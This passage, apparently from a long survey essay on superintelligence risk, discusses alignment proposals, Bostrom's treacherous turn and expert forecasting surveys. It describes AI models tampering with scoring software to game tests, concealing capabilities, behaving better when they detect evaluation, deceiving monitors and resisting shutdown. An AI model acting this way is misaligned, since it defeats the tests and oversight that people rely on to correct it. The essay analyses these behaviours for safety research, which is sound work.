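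METR reported a different kind of misbehaviour in June 2025. Some of the newest models were getting impossibly high scores on its tests by exploiting faults in the scoring software or tampering with the task's set-up, without solving the problem. One model, asked to write a faster program, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. When METR asked the models about such tricks, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it.

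This counts against Thorstad's suggestion that language models, because they understand what people mean, will seldom exploit badly specified goals. These models cheated even though they understood what was meant. The cheating is weaker evidence for goal pursuit in his sense. The models used unintended means to get a high score, but a shortcut on a test is not much like gathering resources or power, and training that rewards high scores may just have taught them to look for shortcuts. METR's findings can be explained without assuming that the models cared about their own survival or wanted lasting control over anyone, so the findings are little direct evidence for catastrophic goal pursuit.

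The cheating is weaker evidence about the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible at every level of intelligence. It does show that a system can know what people want and still do something else, so understanding did not guarantee good conduct at the level machines had reached by 2025. Müller and Cannon could reply that these models were not superintelligent, and that a more intelligent system would have thought harder about what it was doing.

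## Proposals for a good outcome, and whether success could be known

If a machine can know what people want and still do something else, its builders have to make it care about what people want. Philosophers who took the danger seriously proposed several ways to do this. They also had to ask how anyone could tell whether a proposal had worked, since a dangerous machine might behave well while people could still stop it.

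### Chalmers's maxims

Chalmers sums up his advice in seven short maxims. He would prefer human-based AI, meaning emulated or enhanced human brains, to come first. Such systems would probably start with the basic values of the people they came from, which are imperfect in ways we at least understand. Their values would still diverge somewhat, since an emulation that wants to survive might come to care more about emulations than about people with ordinary bodies. Chalmers doubts that anyone could persuade all other AI researchers to wait for human-based AI.

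If other kinds of AI come first, he wants them to have values we approve of. A machine could value fulfilling human values, whatever they turn out to be, but it might then change our values into ones that are easier to fulfil. Or it could directly value the things we value, but then it might compete with us for them. Programmers could write values into a machine that has an explicit utility function. With a machine that learns or evolves, they can only reward or select certain behaviour and hope that suitable values result.

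The first machine's good values might not last. Even if every machine tried to pass its values on, a crisis might force one to build a powerful successor before it had time to get the values right, and any redesign can have unforeseen effects. Small risks add up over many generations. In the earlier example, a hundredfold gain in intelligence took 49 generations. If each has a 99% chance of passing its values on intact, the chance that they survive all 49 is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. At 95% per generation, it is about 8%. But later machines might be much better at checking their successors, in which case the first few generations would be the most dangerous.

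Yudkowsky and others hoped for a mathematical proof that a machine and all its successors would keep certain benign values. Chalmers considered such a proof an ideal worth aiming for, but thought it optimistic to expect the first powerful AI to come with one.

Chalmers also advises going slowly. Designers could give the first systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them, and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. He says this is far from foolproof. A machine that is averse to successors existing, and not just to creating them itself, would have a reason to stop people from building them. Going slowly also requires competitors to do the same, and Chalmers expected commercial and military rivalry to push developers to move quickly.

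The remaining maxims concern confining AI to a virtual world, which Chalmers judged useful early on but unreliable against a superintelligence.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested using a machine to enforce the delay. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, preventing any technology that threatened its work, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly averse to changing its goals, to raising its own intelligence quickly, and to doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

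*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, Goertzel's contribution to the 2012 symposium, presents the Nanny as a plausible form that Chalmers's motivational defeaters might take. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people will become less able to monitor it. He also claimed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good singularity. He disliked the idea because he hated bosses and bureaucracies, but he also disliked government and still considered it necessary.

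Chalmers thought the proposal deserved serious consideration but saw a problem with the timing. A Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time one exists, someone will probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI, making the Nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubted it was feasible. A single breakaway project might also leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

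Goertzel and Chalmers could both be right about the relative difficulty of building the Nanny, since Goertzel compares it with a reliably good superintelligence and Chalmers compares it with an ordinary AI. If the ordinary AI is the easiest of the three to build and the good superintelligence the hardest, the Nanny could arrive before the good superintelligence but too late to stop the ordinary AI.

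Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a safe Nanny would be much easier to build than a good superintelligence. According to *Nanny AI*, they argued that programming the Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly AI. Some of Goertzel's own answers to critics support them. He admits that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly, so he adds the goal of being open to suggestions that it has misunderstood them, but he concedes that it might misunderstand this goal too. He also sets aside Omohundro's drives because he thinks they apply only to AIs that compete with rough equals. But Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown without any competitors, and the Nanny would be explicitly told to stay in charge for up to two centuries.

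A later proposal, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, combines Goertzel's idea with Chalmers's preference for human-based AI. It would have an emulated person watch over the world, and argues that this would be less risky because such a person would be less different from us. But an emulated person would also have human weaknesses, and it is hard to think of anyone who should be trusted with that job.

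### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thought people worried too much about what machines would value. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer law to values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the country to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, we could live comfortably on a small share of a vast economy. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. These methods require each side to understand the other and know what behaviour to expect, but not to share values.

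His commentary in the symposium, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, treats conflict between humans and machines as an ordinary conflict between generations. An older generation that wants to keep some of its power can pay the younger one, by contract, to preserve certain loyalties.

Chalmers answered that the difference in power between humans and machines is far greater than that between old and young people. Humans may have too little to offer for the machines to find contracts worth keeping, and the machines may have little incentive to respect human law. His original article had added that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants. He also mentioned what happened between indigenous and invading societies, an example that suits his argument because invaders often had strict property law among themselves while they took other people's land.

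*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, gives another reason for doubt. Rules help people because they can process only limited information, are prone to favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

Hanson's proposal depends on his condition that one law covers everybody. If many machines had similar power and property of their own to protect, they might hesitate to set a precedent by seizing ours. That gives us some protection, but it would disappear if one system became far more powerful than the rest, as Bostrom fears. Law might also leave us much worse off than shared values would. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, compares what we gain by trading with the world economy to what we would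 gain if pleasing us were that economy's main goal. Chalmers concludes that even Hanson's approach needs machines whose values fall within a suitable range.

### Stating values, or having the machine work them out

Bostrom explains in his book why it is hard to tell a machine what we want. Brundage compares a superintelligence to a genie that does what we asked for, not what we wish we had asked for. He repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy, and seals them all in concrete coffins with a supply of heroin. Its programmers could add that people must stay awake and free to move, but each new condition rules out only the bad outcomes that someone has thought of. A machine that is better at finding solutions will also be better at finding bad outcomes that nobody has thought of.

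Philosophers have argued for centuries about what happiness and justice are, and a programmer would have to define them in computer code. Even a perfect definition of our present values could be disastrous, because it might make our moral mistakes permanent. People in most earlier centuries would have kept slavery if they had been able to fix their values this way.

Bostrom therefore favours an indirect approach, in which people tell the machine how to find out what they want. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). Our extrapolated volition is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but he would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. The machine is supposed to extrapolate everyone's wishes similarly on much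 harder questions, and to act where they cohere, meaning roughly where they agree.

This spares programmers from listing human values, but they still have to specify the extrapolation. They must say what counts as knowing more, and how far a person can change through reflection before the result is no longer what *she* would want. Different answers might lead to different futures. Some disagreements might survive any amount of reflection, which would leave the machine with little guidance. Goertzel called Yudkowsky's proposals extremely speculative and expected them to require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

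Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were more hopeful about the general idea in their survey of proposals, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They considered value learning, in which a machine learns what people value, and human-like architectures the most promising long-term approaches. Developers in 2026 do use a form of learning that avoids having to define happiness in code. They train systems on human writing and reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. But what a rater approves of after a minute's reading may differ from what she would want on reflection, and a system can learn to produce answers that raters like without learning to pursue anything else they want.

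Philosophers still disagree about whether any such method can succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because people have given it human values. They think this story faces serious challenges, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

Indirect methods also make success harder to recognise. Suppose a superintelligence reports that on reflection we would want something that now strikes us as horrible. We would have asked it because it could reason further than we could, so it may be right. But the extrapolation may also have gone wrong. We could not tell which by comparing the answer with our present opinions, and we could not repeat the reasoning ourselves.

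### The treacherous turn as a claim about evidence

Bostrom argues that an AI could be unsafe even if developers released it only after it had always behaved well in many realistic situations in a controlled environment. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent, but starts to pursue its own goals without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any unwelcome goal would have a reason to behave well until then, since people would otherwise change it or turn it off.

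A good test record is therefore what we would see from a safe system and also from a patient unsafe one. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system is safe. Suppose that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the probability that the system is safe is

P(safe | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

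The table starts from *p* = 50% and assumes that each test is independent of the others.

| Chance that an unsafe system passes | Probability of safety after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% | 74% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | over 99.99% |

No number of tests can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones if both always pass, but a long series of tests is very informative if unsafe systems fail even one time in ten. This assumes that the test results are independent, which is optimistic because a system that detects one test will probably detect similar ones.

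In practice, people would not know which kind of unsafe system they might have. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is safe, a 40% chance that it is unsafe and clumsy, passing half its tests, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe and patient, passing all of them. One pass raises the probability of safety to 62.5%, and ten raise it to 83%. Further tests add almost nothing, because the first ten have nearly ruled out the clumsy kind and the tests cannot detect the patient kind. A spotless record can even be slight evidence against safety. If a system is equally likely to be safe or patient, and safe systems fail one test in twenty by mistake while patient ones never fail, a single pass lowers the probability of safety from 50% to 48.7%.

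Bostrom warned against understanding the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might deliberately fail the harder tests to hide how capable it had become. It might accept its own destruction if it expected its programmers to build a replacement with similar goals. It might also cooperate sincerely for years and then discover a way of achieving its goal that happens to be terrible for us.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

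In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher noticed that Bostrom's reply resembles one in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire. Atheists argue that such suffering probably has no purpose, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to judge whether it has a purpose, and that for all we know, the deer's death was necessary for some greater good that only God understands.

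Sceptical theists and Bostrom both argue that we can't safely infer how things are from how they seem when a being that understands far more than we do is involved. Sceptical theists apply this to suffering that seems pointless, and Bostrom applies it to an AI that seems benevolent.

Critics of sceptical theism argue that it undermines much more than its defenders intend. If you came across a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death, and her suffering might be necessary for some greater good, it would be unclear whether you should help her. The philosopher Stephen Law, whose argument Jonback sets out, thinks the same doubt applies to ordinary knowledge. If we can't judge what reasons God might have, we can't say how likely he is to be deceiving us about how the world really is.

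Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for what we infer about AI. If an AI could hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist. Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a program that won a television quiz, might be hiding its intelligence and waiting to act. He sees two opposing ways to respond.

One response is that Bostrom's conclusion is absurd, so his reasoning must be flawed. Engineers rely on tests all the time, and so far this has worked reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's observation that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but people sensibly disregard his point when making plans. On this view, we should still worry about AI but have more confidence in careful testing.

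The other response is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. We have no idea what a superintelligence would think of, so we can't dismiss a scenario because it seems outlandish to us. On this view, we should stop all AI research and hope it is not already too late. Danaher adds in its favour that if God made everything, everything we experience is some evidence about him, whereas a few tests in an artificial environment give us much less evidence about an AI. He does not choose between the two responses, and asks participants in the debate to say how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

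Häggström, who was sympathetic to Bostrom, called the parallel "highly worrying" in a 2015 blog post. He first thought the two cases differed in an important way, because sceptical theists believe that we are in this hopeless position now, whereas Bostrom describes a possible future. But he gave up this distinction when he reached Danaher's suggestion that the deceptive AI might already exist, and admitted that he did not know what to make of it.

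Bayes' rule suggests an answer to that part of the problem. If good behaviour is no evidence either way, it leaves the probability of danger unchanged. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that Watson was a hidden superintelligence should still think so after watching it behave well. The figure was that low partly because Watson's engineers knew what it was made of and what each part was for, and had no reason to think that these parts could together plan in secret. The treacherous turn is therefore a serious problem only for systems that we have some independent reason to think capable of it.

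The comparison with Hume is also weaker than it looks. His doubt applies equally to every prediction and gives no particular reason to expect tomorrow to be different. Bostrom argues that behaviour might change because the AI would gain from behaving differently once people could no longer stop it. Ordinary engineering has similar cases. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. This did not make measurement hopeless, because researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

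Nobody can safely test a superintelligence in the situation that matters most, one in which it could overpower us. A simulation might work, but it would have to deceive a machine that was better than its designers at noticing flaws. The best evidence may come from weaker systems. If the ability to deceive develops gradually, clumsy deceivers should appear before skilled ones, and people can learn from catching them. Bostrom, however, allows for only a brief moment between when an AI first thinks of deceiving people and when it succeeds in hiding that thought. The length of that moment would depend on how quickly the AI's abilities grew.

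### Looking inside, and models that recognise tests

Developers can also examine what happens inside a system. Suppose that 90% of safe systems, but only 30% of patient unsafe ones, would pass a check of their internal workings. Passing would then raise the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 75%, whereas no test of behaviour could have raised it. Bostrom had considered this too, and Danaher quotes him as saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that people might be watching its thoughts and would "adjust its thinking accordingly".

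It is not yet known whether a real system could do so. Planning is different from controlling the internal processes that produce one's plans, and people are much better at planning. Researchers can now identify some of the patterns inside a language model that correspond to particular concepts, though they understand only part of what such a model does. If they keep retraining a model until a check finds nothing wrong, they may also end up with one whose faults the check cannot detect.

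In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that some advanced models recognise when they are being tested. Some models say so in the reasoning they write before answering, and some behave better when they do. Researchers have also found internal patterns that accompany this recognition. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed those patterns.

These findings make passing a test weaker evidence of safety, since an unsafe model that recognises tests is more likely to pass them. They also make it harder to dismiss Bostrom's worry as absurd. But a treacherous turn requires more than recognising a test. A student with no long-term plan may behave better when a teacher is in the room, and a model could learn similar habits from training. The findings also count against the most sceptical reading of Bostrom, on which nobody could discover such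 behaviour, since people did so, partly by looking inside the models.

Internal checks would help less against an AI that has no hidden plan and cooperates sincerely until it discovers a harmful way to achieve its goal. Before that discovery, there would be no deception to find. Developers would have to understand the goal itself well enough to predict what the AI would do with options that neither they nor the AI had thought of yet.

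## Expert surveys and the record of predictions

The arguments about growth, minds and goals give no dates, and most of the probabilities in them are only illustrations, so people who wanted actual figures asked AI researchers. The answers soon became part of the dispute, because believers and sceptics both claimed that the experts agreed with them.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey that the two carried out in 2012 and 2013, partly to get figures for Bostrom's book. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided familiar labels such as "singularity" because people associate them with particular camps.

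Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its creation, and within thirty. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

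| Group | Answered | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years of that | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
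| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The last column gives means, and the other estimates are medians. The overall median probability for superintelligence within two years was only 10%, so most respondents did not expect a very fast takeoff.

People usually quote the bottom row, but it depends heavily on the second group, who attend conferences on general intelligence. They tend to think it is achievable, and they supplied 42% of the answers. Their median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The two conference groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, compared with 6% and 8% for the two more technical groups.

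Two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. People who found the whole subject confused may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a main speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied for an answer. Three responded, and their predicted dates were not especially late, but three answers are far too few to rule out a bias.

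Twenty-eight respondents answered that the chance would never reach 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Counting their answers as later than any date would push the 90% median beyond 2075.

Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is coming, but respondents were divided on its usefulness. On the question about methods, 46% of the general intelligence group thought emulation might be among the most useful approaches, while none of the most cited authors did. Across all groups, cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%, though these two turned out to matter most over the next decade.

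Müller and Bostrom also collected results from older polls. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie reported that 17% said twenty years, 19% said fifty and 25% said more than fifty. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by machines considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 50 of 123 people thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a much stricter standard than "most human professions", which may explain much of the difference from the later survey.

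### The survey of 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, tried to avoid picking a sympathetic sample. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, without mentioning the subject in the invitation. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 (21%) replied. Those who did not reply had broadly similar backgrounds, though they had more citations and had been in the field somewhat longer.

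Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points on a curve of rising probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061, though an average curve can cross 50% at a date that hardly anyone chose. Thorstad's footnote gives 40 years, which is the figure for the median respondent.

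Some respondents got a different question, about when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines *could* be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for high-level machine intelligence. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job too, so all occupations should become automatable no later than high-level machine intelligence arrives.

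The way people were asked for probabilities also mattered. Some named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and others gave the chance for a given year. Those who named years expected the machines sooner. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, so their dates may be a little earlier than the other form would have produced.

The answers about particular jobs contain a further inconsistency. The typical date for automating the work of an AI researcher was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had taken their first degree. That is decades after the date for machines that do *every* task better than people, even though those tasks include AI research. It also reverses the order of events in Good's argument, where machines that can do AI research make the later progress so fast. Researchers may have found it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job.

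The region where respondents earned their first degree made more difference to the main forecast than their seniority or citations did. Those who had studied at Asian universities expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied at North American ones expected it in 74. Nothing in the survey explains this gap, and it is hard to think of a fact about AI that only one group would know.

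The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the long-run effects would be extremely good, 25% that they would be good, 10% that they would be bad and 5% that they would be as bad as human extinction. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, the same as in the earlier survey.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

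On 20 September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level intelligence would arrive came from surveys, and offered a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent one question in March to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for a long record of important work in the field. The association quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it.

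Eighty fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was among the best-known people warning of the danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

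They also thought Etzioni had missed the book's point. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm and that people should start early on preventing it. He writes that his argument does not assume that a breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict exactly when one will come, and he even thought the survey medians gave too little weight to late dates. A forecast of more than 25 years does not refute this argument. Dafoe and Russell remark that by Etzioni's reasoning we should ignore climate change as well.

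Etzioni had added that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling engineers who study reactor meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity. They ended with a warning from nuclear physics, where Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later.

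Etzioni's response appeared below theirs on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that people should judge claims about the risk by data, and that his article had provided some.

The results of the two surveys do not conflict much. An expert with the median views of the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey would give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and only a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Asked in 2016 to choose one of Etzioni's four answers, she would choose "more than 25 years". If she also held her group's average view of the outcome, she would give a 21% chance that things would go badly. Etzioni could therefore count her among the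 experts who see no threat on the horizon, while Bostrom could count her among those who think the danger is serious.

Dafoe and Russell were therefore right that Etzioni's headline did not follow from his question. But their own joke headline, that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable, overstates the result in the other direction, because experts can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable. The survey they preferred had answers from only 29 of the most cited authors, who on average gave good outcomes a 60% probability. Etzioni had not dismissed the danger altogether either, telling Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years but that the matter was not urgent.

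The results of the survey by Grace and colleagues offer some support to both sides. The survey presented part of an argument by Russell about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63% thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Half considered the argument for an intelligence explosion unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% considered it likely. But 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less.

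### How earlier predictions turned out

Müller and Bostrom knew that predictions about AI had a poor reputation. They remarked that people tend to expect human-level machines in about 25 years, no matter when they are asked, and the overall median in their own survey was about 27 years away. The evidence for this tendency came from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

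Four years later, Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that part of this analysis was wrong. The published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

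| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although the numbers in each are small. Specialists in general intelligence make predictions similar to those of futurists, which supports the suspicion that their answers made Müller and Bostrom's overall dates earlier. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away appears in every group but the last. Such a date is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong, though the clustering does not show that anyone chose dates for this reason. Public predictions also come from people who wanted to make them, and Michie's poll suggests that many of their colleagues in the 1970s were more cautious.

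*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published in 2014, examined five cases, including some of Kurzweil's forecasts and Dreyfus's and Searle's arguments against AI. It found that experts were generally overconfident, that explicit models did better than expert judgement, and that predictions of every kind needed wider margins of error.

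The best-known forecasts from writers on superintelligence have had mixed fortunes.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong; he had withdrawn it |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, a singularity by 2045 | Open |
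| Chalmers, 2010 | Surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but more likely than not by 2100 | Open |

Good was wrong about the date, but he had claimed only that the machine would more likely than not be built by then, and even careful forecasters get many such predictions wrong. His error is evidence that he misjudged how hard the problem was. It is much weaker evidence about whether the intelligence explosion he described will happen, because the argument for it does not depend on when it starts.

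Chalmers was more cautious than the others about the near future, perhaps too cautious. His three decades end in 2040, and some people already think machines have reached the human level. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists. The poll defined this as matching a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks the system was not originally trained for. The sample is small, but it shows that people may disagree about whether a forecast has come true even after its date has passed.

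Specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked experts about 32 milestones, each described precisely enough to test. The experts expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about ten years, but chatbots could do so by 2023. They expected AI to take 34 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 43 years, until 2059, to routinely and independently prove new theorems good enough for top journals. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites. One may still dispute whether OpenAI's systems work "routinely" and "independently" enough to meet the milestone, but 2059 now looks far too late, an error in the opposite direction from Good's.

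### The surveys of 2026

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times. The group published the latest round in September 2026, using answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the results. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and used 1,580 of them.

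| Round | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come mainly from Korzekwa and colleagues' report on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Between 2022 and 2023 the first date moved about 13 years closer. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and researchers seem to have been reacting to the new systems. That is reasonable, since those systems were real evidence, but it also suggests that the earlier estimates had little basis. The gap between the two questions still makes no sense, though it has shrunk from 77 years to 56.

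Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in 2023, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

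Few AI researchers appear to regard extinction as their main concern about AI. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they would be more optimistic if AI developed faster (34%) or more slowly (34%) than it does now. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher who assigns a 10% chance to a disaster may still worry more about likelier harms.

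The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a fixed panel of experts for many specific predictions and checks them as the dates pass. It also asks "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record on other questions. According to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article, this is the best attempt that Bloomberg knew of. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Most people could survive such a disaster, so the answers are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' figures for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

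The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also forecasts ordinary uses of AI. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

Some forecasters expect events much sooner than AI Impacts' respondents do. The AI Futures Project, which publishes its own timelines, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. *Portfolio* reports that the institute's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that AI Impacts probably samples too few people from those companies because they now publish less at the venues it draws on. People at these companies may know more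 about coming systems than anyone else, but they also have more to gain if others believe that those systems will be powerful.

### What a survey can show about an unobserved risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and many other articles asked where the number came from. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern machine learning, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures sound scientific but are not based on data.

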